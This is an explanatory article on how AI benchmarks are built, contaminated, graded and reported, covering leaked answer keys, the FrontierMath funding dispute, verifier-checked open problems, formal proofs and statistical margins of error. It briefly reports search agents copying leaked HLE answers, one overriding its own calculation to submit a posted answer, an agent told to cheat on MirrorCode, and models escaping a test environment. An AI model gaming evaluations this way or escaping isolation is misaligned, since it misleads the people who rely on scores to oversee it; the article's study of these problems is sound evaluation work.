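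MaxxBench does this for 89 tasks from the programming benchmark DeepSWE, by changing their requirements or starting code. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0% on the altered tasks, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. The altered tasks may be harder, which could explain some of the drop. Testing a model that had never seen DeepSWE would help to show how much. Each altered task also needs a new solution and new tests, which carry the same risk of mistakes as the originals.

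### Answers on the web

After releasing HLE, its organisers removed questions whose answers were easy to find online. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* explains that they flagged each question that a model answered correctly only when it had search tools, then checked it by hand. Scores on the whole set barely changed. But the answers to the remaining questions are also online, because the dataset is public.

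Han and colleagues tested three search agents made by Perplexity in mid-2025. On about 3.4% of HLE questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the question from Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets. In one case, the agent saw that its own calculation disagreed with the posted answer and submitted the posted answer anyway. Blocking the site reduced accuracy on the affected questions by about 15 percentage points, which would lower the overall HLE score by only about half a point.

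Answers can also turn up on other sites. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 items from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. It scored 97% without search and 99% with it, so the leaks had little room to raise its score. Another agent, Valyu, found no leaked MedQA answers, apparently because it searches selected sources such as the medical literature database PubMed. But on a benchmark derived from PubMed articles, its leakage rate was 78%.

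The main effect Wang and colleagues report is that scores on 149 HLE questions in biology and chemistry were inflated by up to four points. This figure matches the difference between the score on all the questions and the score on those whose search results contained no suspicious link. But the two groups of questions may differ in difficulty, and the agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149, which could add at most two points to its score. The inflation could be higher if their detector missed some leaks.

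Evaluators can block websites, limit searches to pages published before the benchmark, or give every agent the same sealed library. Each method may also remove useful information that a real user's agent could find. Han and colleagues found that restricting searches to earlier pages lowered HLE scores, but they remained well above the scores without search. A date filter also depends on accurate publication dates, which many pages lack.

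The alternative is to allow searches and inspect what the agent did. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used a language model to search its records of past tests, and people checked the cases the model found. Some agents had read published solutions to old security puzzles. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o3 had looked up a later version of the code in two of 498 tasks. Outsiders often can't check commercial agents this way, because companies may show only a summary and a list of links.

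Cutting off the network doesn't remove answers left in the test environment, such as a fix in the project's version history. Isolation can also fail. According to Angulo and colleagues, models got out of a test environment in July 2026.

### Public or private items

Designers can also keep some or all items in a private held-out set, as HLE's organisers did with some of their questions. The organisers also list models released after HLE separately, because their developers had access to the public set.

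A held-out set gradually loses its protection if evaluators use it to test commercial models. Truong, Wang and colleagues note in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that the evaluator has to send every question to the company that runs the model, which may store it. School exams have less of this problem because few students can remember every question. Private benchmarks therefore need replacement questions or agreements about what companies may keep, and even then privacy doesn't seem to delay saturation.

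Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. FutureHouse and Alibaba could check HLE's answers because anyone could download them. CritPt's answers were private, so the physicists who audited it had to work out their own. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds that private benchmarks give their owners sole control over the items, the scoring and who may take part.

Truong and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching answers to the key, and the formula for the total score. The design is the explanation of what the benchmark should measure, with evidence that it does so. The organisation behind the SAT, an American university entrance test, similarly guards its current questions but publishes its specifications and studies of how well scores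 predict university grades.

Their other case studies show why it matters who holds the test items. NIST tests face recognition software on hidden images, publishes detailed results, and sells no competing product. Scale AI runs private leaderboards for language models but also sells training data, which could resemble its test questions even if no question leaks. Stanford's HELM publishes almost everything, so anyone can check it or train on it.

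The compromise hides too much if it also hides the grader's matching rule. Publishing the design alone would not have revealed that PHYBench's grader was rejecting correct formulas, but a designer can also publish the grader's code without revealing any questions. Supporters of full openness would also publish the questions and deal with leaks by continually adding new ones. Others consider reproducibility less important than keeping the questions out of training data.

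### The FrontierMath dispute

OpenAI funded Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a benchmark whose new and mostly unpublished problems were meant to keep it safe from contamination. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, from January 2025, explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the statements and solutions of all but 50 held-out problems, for which it would receive only the statements.

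Epoch had announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI, because its contract barred it from doing so without OpenAI's permission. It received permission shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model, which set a record on FrontierMath. Epoch then disclosed the funding, but not who owned the problems or could see them. Many mathematicians who had written problems didn't know about the arrangement. Epoch conceded that the contract had allowed it to tell them an AI company was paying, and that it should have done so more systematically.

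In a reply to the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes him saying that Epoch "should have pushed harder" for openness from the start. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they took part. It remained free to test any company's models and publish the results.

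None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems, but outsiders had to rely on a verbal promise. A company can also benefit from seeing a test without training on it, for example by choosing the model version that scores best. Epoch was still finalising the held-out set in January, after OpenAI announced o3's record, so the complete set could not have been used to check the result at the time.

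Fifty problems are also too few to detect a modest advantage. If a model's true success rate were 25% on both the 250 problems that OpenAI could see in full and the 50 held-out ones, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 13 points between the two scores. A company that had the problem statements could also pay mathematicians to solve them, although Epoch would at least have made this expensive.

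Wohnig and colleagues propose a way to rely less on trust. Before a test, its organisers would publish a hash of each question and answer, a short code calculated from the text that changes if any character does. After the test, they would release some of the items so that anyone could recalculate the hashes and confirm that the text hadn't changed. They would then retire those items and write new ones. Outsiders could check the released answers for errors, but only after the scores had come out. A matching hash also can't show whether anyone saw an item before the test.

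## Tasks with no answer key

An unsolved problem has no known answer that could leak or be entered wrongly in the key. Avoiding wrong answers matters because in June 2026 Epoch AI had to correct errors in 42% of the problems in the original FrontierMath. But the grader also has no answer to compare a response with. Much ordinary work also lacks a single reference answer, because two good logos or business plans may have nothing in common.

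### Unsolved problems that a program can check

Some solutions are hard to find but easy to check. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half of their positions. For years nobody could find one with 668 rows. There are 2^446,224 ways to fill a grid that size, too many to try, but a computer can check a proposed grid in seconds by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

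This matrix was one of the targets in FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of 50 unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that working mathematicians propose the problems and a board of three mathematicians reviews them. A problem in the lowest of the four tiers, "Moderately Interesting", must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. The highest tier, "Breakthrough", is for results that most mathematicians would want to know about, whatever their field.

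Contributors write the checking program, called a verifier, along with an account of the problem's history and the exact prompt for the model. According to a call for contributors on the website of 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics video channel, their pay depends mostly on how complex the verifier is. Because the problem has no known solution, Epoch tests each verifier on variants that mathematicians have solved.

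Some verifiers accept strong evidence instead of proof. For example, mathematicians believe that factoring certain large numbers within a set time would require a general breakthrough. A program can easily check a model's factors, but correct factors would not prove that the model's method always works.

Suitable problems remain scarce, and Burnham said on the Epoch AI podcast that he had not been impressed by the ones models suggested. Some of the problems people chose also proved unsuitable. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, Epoch removed two in July 2026 because their verifiers could not reliably recognise correct solutions. One required an algorithm to decide whether changing a single crossing would untie a knot. Epoch later dropped another because the counterexample it required might be too large to check.

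Epoch AI later decided that the first problem AI solved was not notable enough, and removed it too. *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes the problem as a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried several times to prove it and failed. The conjecture was too recent to meet the ten-year rule.

Epoch runs leading models four times on each problem, with up to a million tokens per run. It publishes no percentage scores, because it retires each problem once somebody solves it, and it no longer displays failed attempts. A solution counts only after a mathematician confirms it. In August 2026 Epoch provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix, which a team of three people and Claude had found. The day before, it had credited people with another solution, a polynomial whose roots have the symmetries of a group called M23. AI had also contributed to that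 work, but one of the authors said it would be practically impossible to separate the human and AI contributions.

Several more solutions of this kind followed, so in September Epoch introduced the label "human + AI" for problems that AI did not solve alone but that people probably would not have solved without it. These results record what people and models have achieved together, regardless of method or cost, but do not show which model is best.

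Epoch also sells access to the verifiers, and OpenAI is the only buyer so far. On an ordinary benchmark, a developer who could check unlimited attempts against the key would soon have all the answers. A solution that passes one of these verifiers is still new mathematics, unless the model has exploited a fault in the verifier. Daniel Litt, a member of the editorial board, warns of such faults in commentary published by Epoch AI and considers human review essential.

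A verifier can confirm that an object exists, but not that none exists. Epoch estimates that 5 to 20 of the 50 problems have no solution that a verifier could accept. Litt concludes that nobody will know when models have reached the maximum score.

The restriction to checkable objects also excludes most theorems. Dan Romik, another board member, points out that the format would suit a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis but not a proof. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts how Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the hypothesis in November 2026 with the help of Claude models. The benchmark therefore could not have included AI's best-known mathematical result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the solutions to 372 open problems that OpenAI released in October. Only 78 (21%) are counterexamples, and most of the rest prove or disprove a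 general statement.

### Rebuilding an existing program

In the MirrorCode benchmark, a model rebuilds an existing program without seeing its source code. The designers don't need to write an answer key, because they can run the original program on any input and record what it prints. METR funded the benchmark (Rein, 2026, *MirrorCode*).

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes 25 target programs, including file utilities, programming language interpreters, and tools for cryptography and data compression. Each comes with hundreds or thousands of tests, and the model never sees about a third of them. To pass, the model's program must print exactly what the original prints in every test, including error messages.

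The hidden tests prevent a model from passing by storing the right output for each visible test. A model might also call the original program instead of replacing it, so the grader runs the new code on a separate system where the original is missing. Epoch told an agent to cheat in any way it could, but the agent never succeeded against the current version.

In an example from Epoch AI, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, but nobody has timed one. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, so they failed under the benchmark's rule. A run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Claude Opus 4.7 led at launch with 56%, and no model could complete the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An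 AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*.

Many of the smaller tasks were no longer difficult by the release, because a model can keep correcting its program against the visible tests. When its working memory fills up, it summarises what it has done and continues. During development, models reliably completed programs of up to tens of thousands of lines. Adamczewski's best guess was that, with a larger budget, they would manage around 100,000 lines.

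His remedy is to use larger programs. Epoch's leaderboard already omits the smallest programs and tests each model on 15 of the larger ones, in two programming languages with three attempts at each task, for a total of 90 attempts. Those attempts would cost about $23,000 at the price of the gotree run, or $234,000 at $2,600 each. Larger programs make the benchmark harder for models without making it much harder to design, but they also make it more expensive to run.

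The original programs are open source, so models may have been trained on their code. Epoch tested for memorization and found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorized, and failed to rebuild some that they had memorized. Memorization therefore can't explain most of the results, though it may have helped.

The benchmark also measures only part of what makes a program good. Bugs in the original count as correct behavior, and the tests don't measure whether another programmer could understand the new code. Engineers also rarely start with a working copy of the software they are asked to write. For a later benchmark, Adamczewski suggests asking models to speed up widely used software, such as the compiler for the Rust programming language. The results could still be measured automatically and would be useful.

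### Formal proofs

A proof checker such as Lean can check proofs of general theorems, which verifiers for mathematical objects cannot do. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom use this method for 68 conjectures from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these problems, chose them from 652 that were still open, taking only those whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A disproof also counts, so a false conjecture is still a fair task.

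A program called Comparator checks each submission. It confirms that the model has proved exactly the statement it was given and has assumed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. It then runs the whole proof through Lean's kernel, the core program that applies the rules of logic, so the model gains nothing by altering its own copy of Lean or redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial.

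Five models each made one attempt at every conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 (3%), and the other four models settled none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought GPT-6 Astra's total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000. These results are for models from late summer 2026, and people working with AI have solved dozens of open problems since then.

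One of the five was a question from 1931 that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". No two subsets of 1, 2, 4, 8 have the same sum. The same is true of 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in a set of n numbers with this property must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that no fixed fraction works. A verifier could check any particular set, but not a conclusion about infinitely many sets. The solution doesn't count towards the 3% because it cost $405, which was over the limit. The run exceeded the limit because OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, and the prices Epoch used instead were too low.

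The formal statement may still fail to express what the mathematician intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. The claim that n − 1 is less than n for every natural number n therefore fails when n is 0, since both sides are 0. If a formal conjecture contained such an expression, a model might disprove it with this one case without answering the intended question.

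Adamczewski and Bloom describe a less trivial case from an earlier project, in which an AI agent worked through 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. It resolved nine, but these results settled only four problems beyond dispute. In another problem, the answer depended on what "density" meant. The agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and the claim is still open under a third.

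For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom reviewed the 18 statements that Epoch had automatically translated into Lean. The other 50 came from a public library, and where it offered several versions, he chose the one that best represented the problem. Finding someone to check the statements is harder when hundreds of results arrive at once. About 42% of the solutions OpenAI released in October came with a complete Lean proof, but four days after the release, Leech and colleagues found that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

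Marro and colleagues object that much important work is difficult or impossible to formalise. They also argue that people have to trust the AI they wanted to test if its formal proof is too long to read. This argument is weak because the proof assistant's kernel checks every step, regardless of who wrote it. People only have to read the statement being proved, which is usually far shorter than the proof.

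A low score may understate a model's mathematical ability. The model might find a correct argument but fail to translate it into Lean, or run out of money because the argument depends on standard results that nobody has formalised. Epoch chose custom verifiers for its Open Problems partly to separate the ability to find an argument from the ability to formalise it.

### People and rubrics

People can judge work that no program can check. Burnham discussed three benchmarks of professional work on the podcast:

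| Benchmark | Tasks | Who grades | Against what |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Self-contained tasks from a wide range of office work | People | Their judgement of the finished document |
| APEX-Agents | Corporate law, management consulting and investment banking | A language model | A detailed rubric |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects from the website Upwork | People | The client's brief and the work that the client accepted |

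The rubrics in APEX-Agents can be very specific. In Burnham's example, a model has to decide whether a data breach violated European privacy law, and it loses a point if it doesn't say whether the company breached a particular clause of its contract.

Graders on the Remote Labor Index decide whether the client for each project would probably have been satisfied with the AI's version. The index contains about a hundred projects. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them when the index appeared in October 2025, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

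This increase makes grading harder. Burnham recalled that a model asked to draw the Superman logo submitted an unrecognisable blob, which anyone can reject at a glance. A grader needs more time, and perhaps some training in design, to tell a good logo from one that a client would send back, and two competent graders may disagree. Small differences between high scores will therefore mean less than the rise from 2.5% did.

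Human grading takes the same amount of work for every new model. If three graders each spent 20 minutes on each of 100 projects, each model would require 100 hours of grading. Adamczewski guessed that GDPval cost millions of dollars to build.

Adamczewski and Bloom describe a project called First Proof, whose organisers collected ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published. Four AI systems submitted 39 proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Thirty experts reviewed the proofs as they would journal papers, with two or three experts per proof, which came to roughly 80 to 120 reports. For seven of the ten problems, at least one proof passed. The reviewers could also ask for revisions and comment on originality and citations, which Lean cannot do, but their judgements were subjective.

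Burnham would like to use existing contests and reviews to judge AI work. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, the usual judges marked Google's solutions without knowing they came from an AI. He suggests doing the same at short-story competitions and academic conferences. Some fields are already short of reviewers, though, so the AI companies might have to pay for the extra work.

A language model can apply a rubric much more cheaply than a person. *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (Hughes and Alexander, 2026) describes such a grader, developed from 40 student projects. Two people marked each project on a 45-point rubric with 17 categories, discussed their disagreements and made the instructions more precise. The researchers then compared the human marks with those from an automatic grader based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the grader to assess five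 projects from each of seven AI models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85% and GPT-4o scored 32%, with the boundary between a B+ and an A− at 80%.

The meaning of such a score depends partly on the rubric. One point was for avoiding a list of banned words, which is easy to check but has little to do with data science. Most models got full or nearly full marks for their titles, but none did for their abstracts. Because the grader and the winner both came from Anthropic, Hughes and Alexander also compared GPT-5.2's marks with the human ones and found similar results.

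LLM judges make errors even with an answer key, and the rubric itself may also be faulty. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request to add a column of totals to a spreadsheet and leave the other sheets alone. A rubric might check that the column exists, that the totals are right and that the other sheets are unchanged. It would give the same mark to a model that entered formulas and to one that pasted in the numbers, although the pasted totals won't update when someone edits the data.

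The designer can find such gaps by comparing several attempts and checking whether the rubric accounts for the differences. Hasanbeig and colleagues automated this and tested it on 259 spreadsheet tasks. Rubrics that a model had written from the task alone passed 42.6% of the wrong spreadsheets. The improved rubrics still passed 29.5%, but failed none of the 190 spreadsheets that the benchmark's own checker had accepted. The comparison favours their method because it could also use the reference solution to write the rubrics.

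The reference solutions were sometimes wrong too. The researchers examined 19 tasks where attempts by three models had led to changes in the rubric, and AI reviewers found the reference wrong in 11. But some changes made the rubric worse, for instance by accepting a mistake that all three models had made.

### Letting models find one another's errors

Rubrics and human graders work only while somebody can recognise a good answer. Marro and colleagues consider what happens when that is no longer possible, which they call the "post-comprehension regime". They define it by four conditions, any of which would be enough:

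1. People can't reliably write questions that the best models fail.
2. People can't confirm that a proposed reference answer is right.
3. People can't judge a complete answer.
4. People can't tell whether a question is difficult or just ambiguous.

They expect all four to hold as models improve, partly because longer questions tend to become ambiguous faster than they become difficult.

One proposal for grading tasks with no answer key counts an answer as correct if no critic can demonstrate an error in it. This relies on the fact that people can often check a specific error in an answer they could not assess as a whole. For example, a reader who can't follow a 50-page proof may still be able to confirm that a formula on page 12 fails when x = 2.

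The procedure works as follows:

1. A model writes a question and answers it.
2. The other models look for errors in that answer and for ambiguities in the question. If any of them proves its case, the question is out.
3. Each of the other models answers the question.
4. The model that wrote the question accepts each answer or names a specific fault. The fault may be an error or a gap that makes the answer impossible to check.
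5. The two models debate the alleged fault, and the remaining models vote on it. If they don't all agree, a person decides.

A simpler version of the item response formula that Land and Bikel used to find wrong answer keys turns the results into scores. The chance that an answer survives depends only on the gap between the model's strength and the question's difficulty. It is 50% when the two are equal and 73% when the strength is one unit higher. The difficulties are estimated from the results along with the models' strengths, so nobody has to label the questions as easy or hard.

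Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for a total of 352 questions and 2,464 possible answers. About 77% of those possible answers were to questions that survived the first round of criticism. People had to settle only 61 disputes in the main experiment. Including preliminary work, the models cost about $3,300 and the human checking took roughly 90 hours.

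The resulting ranking agreed well with those from three mathematics competitions, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.85. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models differed so much that even a crude benchmark should rank them roughly correctly. Ranking several leading models with close scores would be a harder test.

An answer can survive because it is correct or because its critic missed the error. Of the 1,226 answers counted as correct, 1,201 were accepted because the model that wrote the question raised no objection. To check for missed errors, GPT-5.4 compared pairs of surviving answers to the same question. In 4% of the pairs the answers contradicted each other, so at least one must have been wrong. The figure was at most 0.4% when both answers came from leading models, but those models may share mistakes, and this comparison would miss two identical wrong answers.

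The experiment also couldn't test the method in its intended setting, because the human judges had degrees in mathematics or computer science and could still follow the arguments. As a substitute, Marro and colleagues let weak models settle the disputes, and the ranking hardly changed even with GPT-3.5 as the judge. This supports the idea that checking an alleged error takes less skill than avoiding one. It doesn't show that people could check errors in mathematics far beyond their understanding, where even a single step might be incomprehensible.

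Benchmarks of unsolved problems suggest that the first two conditions are less serious than Marro and colleagues think, at least in mathematics. Erdős posed many questions he couldn't answer, and Lean can check a solution that nobody yet understands. The method Marro and colleagues propose would be more useful for arguments that are hard to formalise but still contain errors a critic can point to. They don't recommend it for subjective questions, or for fields where a wrong answer may contain no identifiable mistake.

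### Costs and trust

| Approach | What it can measure | Cost | What people have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolved problems with a verifier | Finding objects or algorithms that a program can check | A custom verifier for each problem | The verifier and the mathematicians who confirm solutions |
| Rebuilding a program | Writing software to an exact specification | $251 to $2,600 for the long runs described above | That the tests are thorough and the model has not memorised the code |
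| Formal proof | Settling conjectures that Lean can express | Up to $300 per attempt, plus expert review of each statement | The formal statement and the proof checker |
| Human grading | Any work that a competent person can judge | Graders' time for every response | The graders' judgement |
| Rubric with an LLM judge | Work whose important qualities someone can list | Writing and testing each rubric, then a small charge per response | The rubric and the judge |
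| Criticism by other models | Relative ability in fields where errors are easy to point out | About $9 and 15 minutes of human time per question | That the critics find the errors |

The costs in the last row are the experiment's totals divided by 352 questions, so they include some preliminary work.

Proof checkers and reference programs require the least trust, but they work only if someone specifies the task exactly. They could not be used to assess a health officer's plan for distributing the remaining vaccine doses, although experienced colleagues could judge it and might disagree.

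Human grading also becomes relatively cheaper as tasks get longer. It was impractical for benchmarks with thousands of short questions, but if a single attempt costs $2,600, a specialist who spends a day grading the result at $100 an hour adds less than a third to the cost. Adamczewski therefore thinks human grading could make sense for benchmarks with a few very long tasks.

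## Reading the scores, and when developers cite them

Most people see a benchmark score in an announcement by the company that developed the model. To judge the score, they need to know how much chance could have affected it and why the company chose to publish it.

### The margin of error

If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of error. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% on HLE's 2,500 questions, so its standard error is √(0.08 × 0.92/2,500), or 0.54 points, and its margin is ±1.1 points. The results table in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* lists the same margin. The formula also reproduces the table's margins of ±0.6 for GPT-4o at 2.7% and ±1.7 for GPT-5 at 25.3%.

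One entry on the leaderboard that Scale AI kept until August 2025 mistakenly reads 7.24 ± 76.00. The margin should be about 1.0. The 76 comes from the next column, which measures how poorly a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

The margin shows how much the score might have differed if the organisers had chosen another 2,500 questions of the same kind. It doesn't cover errors in the answer key or in grading. Averaging several runs reduces the error from variation in a model's answers, but not the error from having few questions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a technical report published with the model, gives an average of 87.0% over five runs on GPQA Diamond. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so the margin is still up to 4.7 points. Gemini 3 Pro's lead in the same table, 91.9% to 87.0%, amounts to about ten questions.

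When two models answer the same questions, the difference between their scores depends only on the questions that one solves and the other doesn't. If the first model alone solves b of the n questions and the second alone solves c, the difference is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/n. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* put Claude Fable 5 first in August 2026 with 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 second with 54.9%, based on one attempt at each of 2,158 text-only questions. The gap is 13 questions, or 0.6 points. If the models differed on 20% of the questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be 1.9 points, so another set of questions could easily reverse the order.

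Scale AI ranked one model above another only if their margins of error didn't overlap. Eight models with scores from 7.2% to 8.3% therefore shared 13th place. This rule keeps people from reading much into tiny differences, but it is stricter than necessary. Two models that scored 21.6% ± 1.6 and 19.2% ± 1.5 shared second place because their ranges overlapped slightly. The margin of error on the difference between them is √(1.6² + 1.5²), or 2.2 points, less than the 2.4-point difference in their scores.

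### Scores near zero and near the maximum

Margins of error are smallest at the two ends of the scale, which can make very low and very high scores look precise. But a real improvement also moves the score less there. The table assumes that the chance of solving a question follows the same S-shaped curve as in item response theory, and that all 2,500 questions are equally difficult. It shows the effect of one small improvement in ability at different starting points:

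| Starting score | Gain from the improvement, in points | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 8% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 98% | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The improvement is larger than the margin of error in the middle of the range, but only about half the margin or less at the ends. In practice, this contrast is smaller because questions vary in difficulty.

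Guessing also makes scores near zero hard to interpret. About 24% of HLE's questions are multiple choice with at least five options, so a model that guessed on those and failed all the others would score up to 4.8% on average. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored less than that, probably because the difficulty filter had removed many of the questions they happened to get right. The gap between GPT-4o's 2.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's 4.6% is too large to be chance, but it could come from different guessing habits rather than different knowledge. This supports the organisers' warning that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

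The formula doesn't work for a model that solves nothing, because it gives a standard error of zero. A model with a true success rate of 4.3% would still fail all 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős about one time in 20. GPT-6 Astra's two-to-none lead on that benchmark is also weak evidence that it is the better model, because if two successes were split at random between two equally good models, one of them would get both half the time.

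When models score near the top of a benchmark, a few flawed questions can decide their ranking, and the noise ceiling limits how high any of them can score.

### HLE's scores from January 2025 to September 2026

The best models scored below 10% on HLE when it appeared and above 60% less than two years later. Some of these scores come from models that worked alone, and others from models that could search the web or run code. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* criticizes the official leaderboard for leaving out runs with tools. It also reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all answered incorrectly when asked for the record score.

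The first high score on HLE came from an agent that used tools. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced the agent, which could browse the web and run Python, and reported its accuracy as 26.6%. OpenAI used the early version of the exam, with more than 3,000 questions, on which o1 scored 9.1%, compared with 8.0% on the final version.

R&D World (2026) collected 2026 figures from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own documents up to June, and Vellum repeated the figures Anthropic published in September.

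| Date | Model | Without tools | With tools | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | GPT-4o to DeepSeek R1 | 2.7–8.5% | | HLE's organisers |
| February 2025 | OpenAI deep research | | 26.6% | OpenAI |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | | HLE's organisers |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | | Zhai and colleagues |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | Anthropic |
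| By June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | OpenAI |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | Anthropic |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 55.5% | | Artificial Analysis |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | Anthropic |

DeepSeek R1 and the models tested by Zhai and colleagues and by Artificial Analysis answered only the text questions.

Deep research scored 26.6% with tools in February 2025, and GPT-5 did not reach roughly that score without tools until August. Attributing the whole increase from o1's 9.1% to deep research's 26.6% to a better model would therefore have overestimated the model's improvement.

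Tools also make less difference to the latest models. They added about 11 points for GPT-5.5, eight for Mythos Preview and four for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's best score with tools changed by well under the margin of about 1.9 points between April and September 2026. The remaining questions may be unusually hard, or many may have wrong answer keys, though a score of 65% is still below the lowest estimate of the noise ceiling.

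Companies also differ in what they count as a run with tools. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 compares a run with extended reasoning and no tools to a run with tools and no extended reasoning, so the difference in scores reflects both changes. Anthropic also checked the second run for correct responses that might have come from the web. It flagged responses that contained the words "last exam", responses for which the model had visited sites known to hold answers, and responses that another Claude model labeled suspicious. People reviewed these and marked the confirmed cases wrong. A developer that skipped this step would report a higher score for the same model.

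### Developers' figures and independent ones

Anthropic reported a score of 57.8% for Fable 5 without tools, about two points above the figure from Artificial Analysis. Refusals may explain part of the gap. Fable 5's safeguards stop it from answering some questions about biology, chemistry and computer security, and Claude Opus 4.8 can answer in its place. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded such substitutions in about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on scientific questions, including some from HLE.

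*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports a lower score, 53%, from a test in which Fable 5 refused 9% of HLE's questions. If the refusals counted as wrong, the model was right on 58% of the questions it answered, almost exactly Anthropic's figure. A customer who asks about biochemistry may care more about the 53%, and one who wants to know how much the model has learned may prefer the 58%.

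Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA Diamond scores with its own for one model per company. For seven of these models, including Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, the two scores differed by less than three points and by no more than one standard error. The developers' scores were higher for five and lower for two. So companies' published scores are usually about right, at least on this benchmark, but comparing them with independent scores can't show which results companies leave out.

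### Whether developers wait for scores to rise

People who follow AI sometimes complain that companies ignore a hard benchmark while their models fail it and start citing it once scores rise. The complaint has no well-known author, and the evidence for it is anecdotal. HLE is a useful case because it was public, cheap to run and very hard when it appeared.

These seem to be the first scores that four large developers reported in a major announcement:

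| Developer | Date | Model | Score | How the developer presented it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February 2025 | Deep research | 26.6% with tools | As a new record, beside its older models' low scores |
| Google | March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.8% without tools | As a record for models without tools |
| xAI | July 2025 | Grok 4 | 25.4% without tools, 44.4% with tools for the "Heavy" version | As a record |
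| Anthropic | November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Shown in a chart | As a significant improvement, but outside the summary table |

None of the four companies began with a score below 10%, although Anthropic had a newly released model in that range (HLE's organisers measured Claude 4 Sonnet at 7.8%). Three of the four began with a record. We would expect this if the complaint were right, but there are other possible reasons.

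Differences of about a point between scores near 3% carry little information, and a company could reasonably leave them out. That doesn't justify leaving out a score of 8% on 2,500 questions, which is accurate to about a point and from which customers can learn that the model fails more than nine questions in ten. Omitting a low score is easier to excuse when the benchmark is small.

OpenAI cited HLE about ten days after its release, so adoption can be very fast when a company has a good result. Google took about two months and xAI nearly six. They may have been slow to add the test or may have waited for a better score, and we can't tell which from the dates alone. Anthropic's case also has an innocent explanation, since the system card for Opus 4.5 included a capabilities section to give a fuller picture of the model, and HLE appeared there with many other benchmarks.

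That leaves the possibility that developers choose flattering results. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counted 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. Suppose a new model is no better than its predecessor, and chance makes their scores differ on each of 20 benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The five largest gains will average about 1.8 points. By publishing only those five results, a company could make the new model look consistently better even though every score was accurate.

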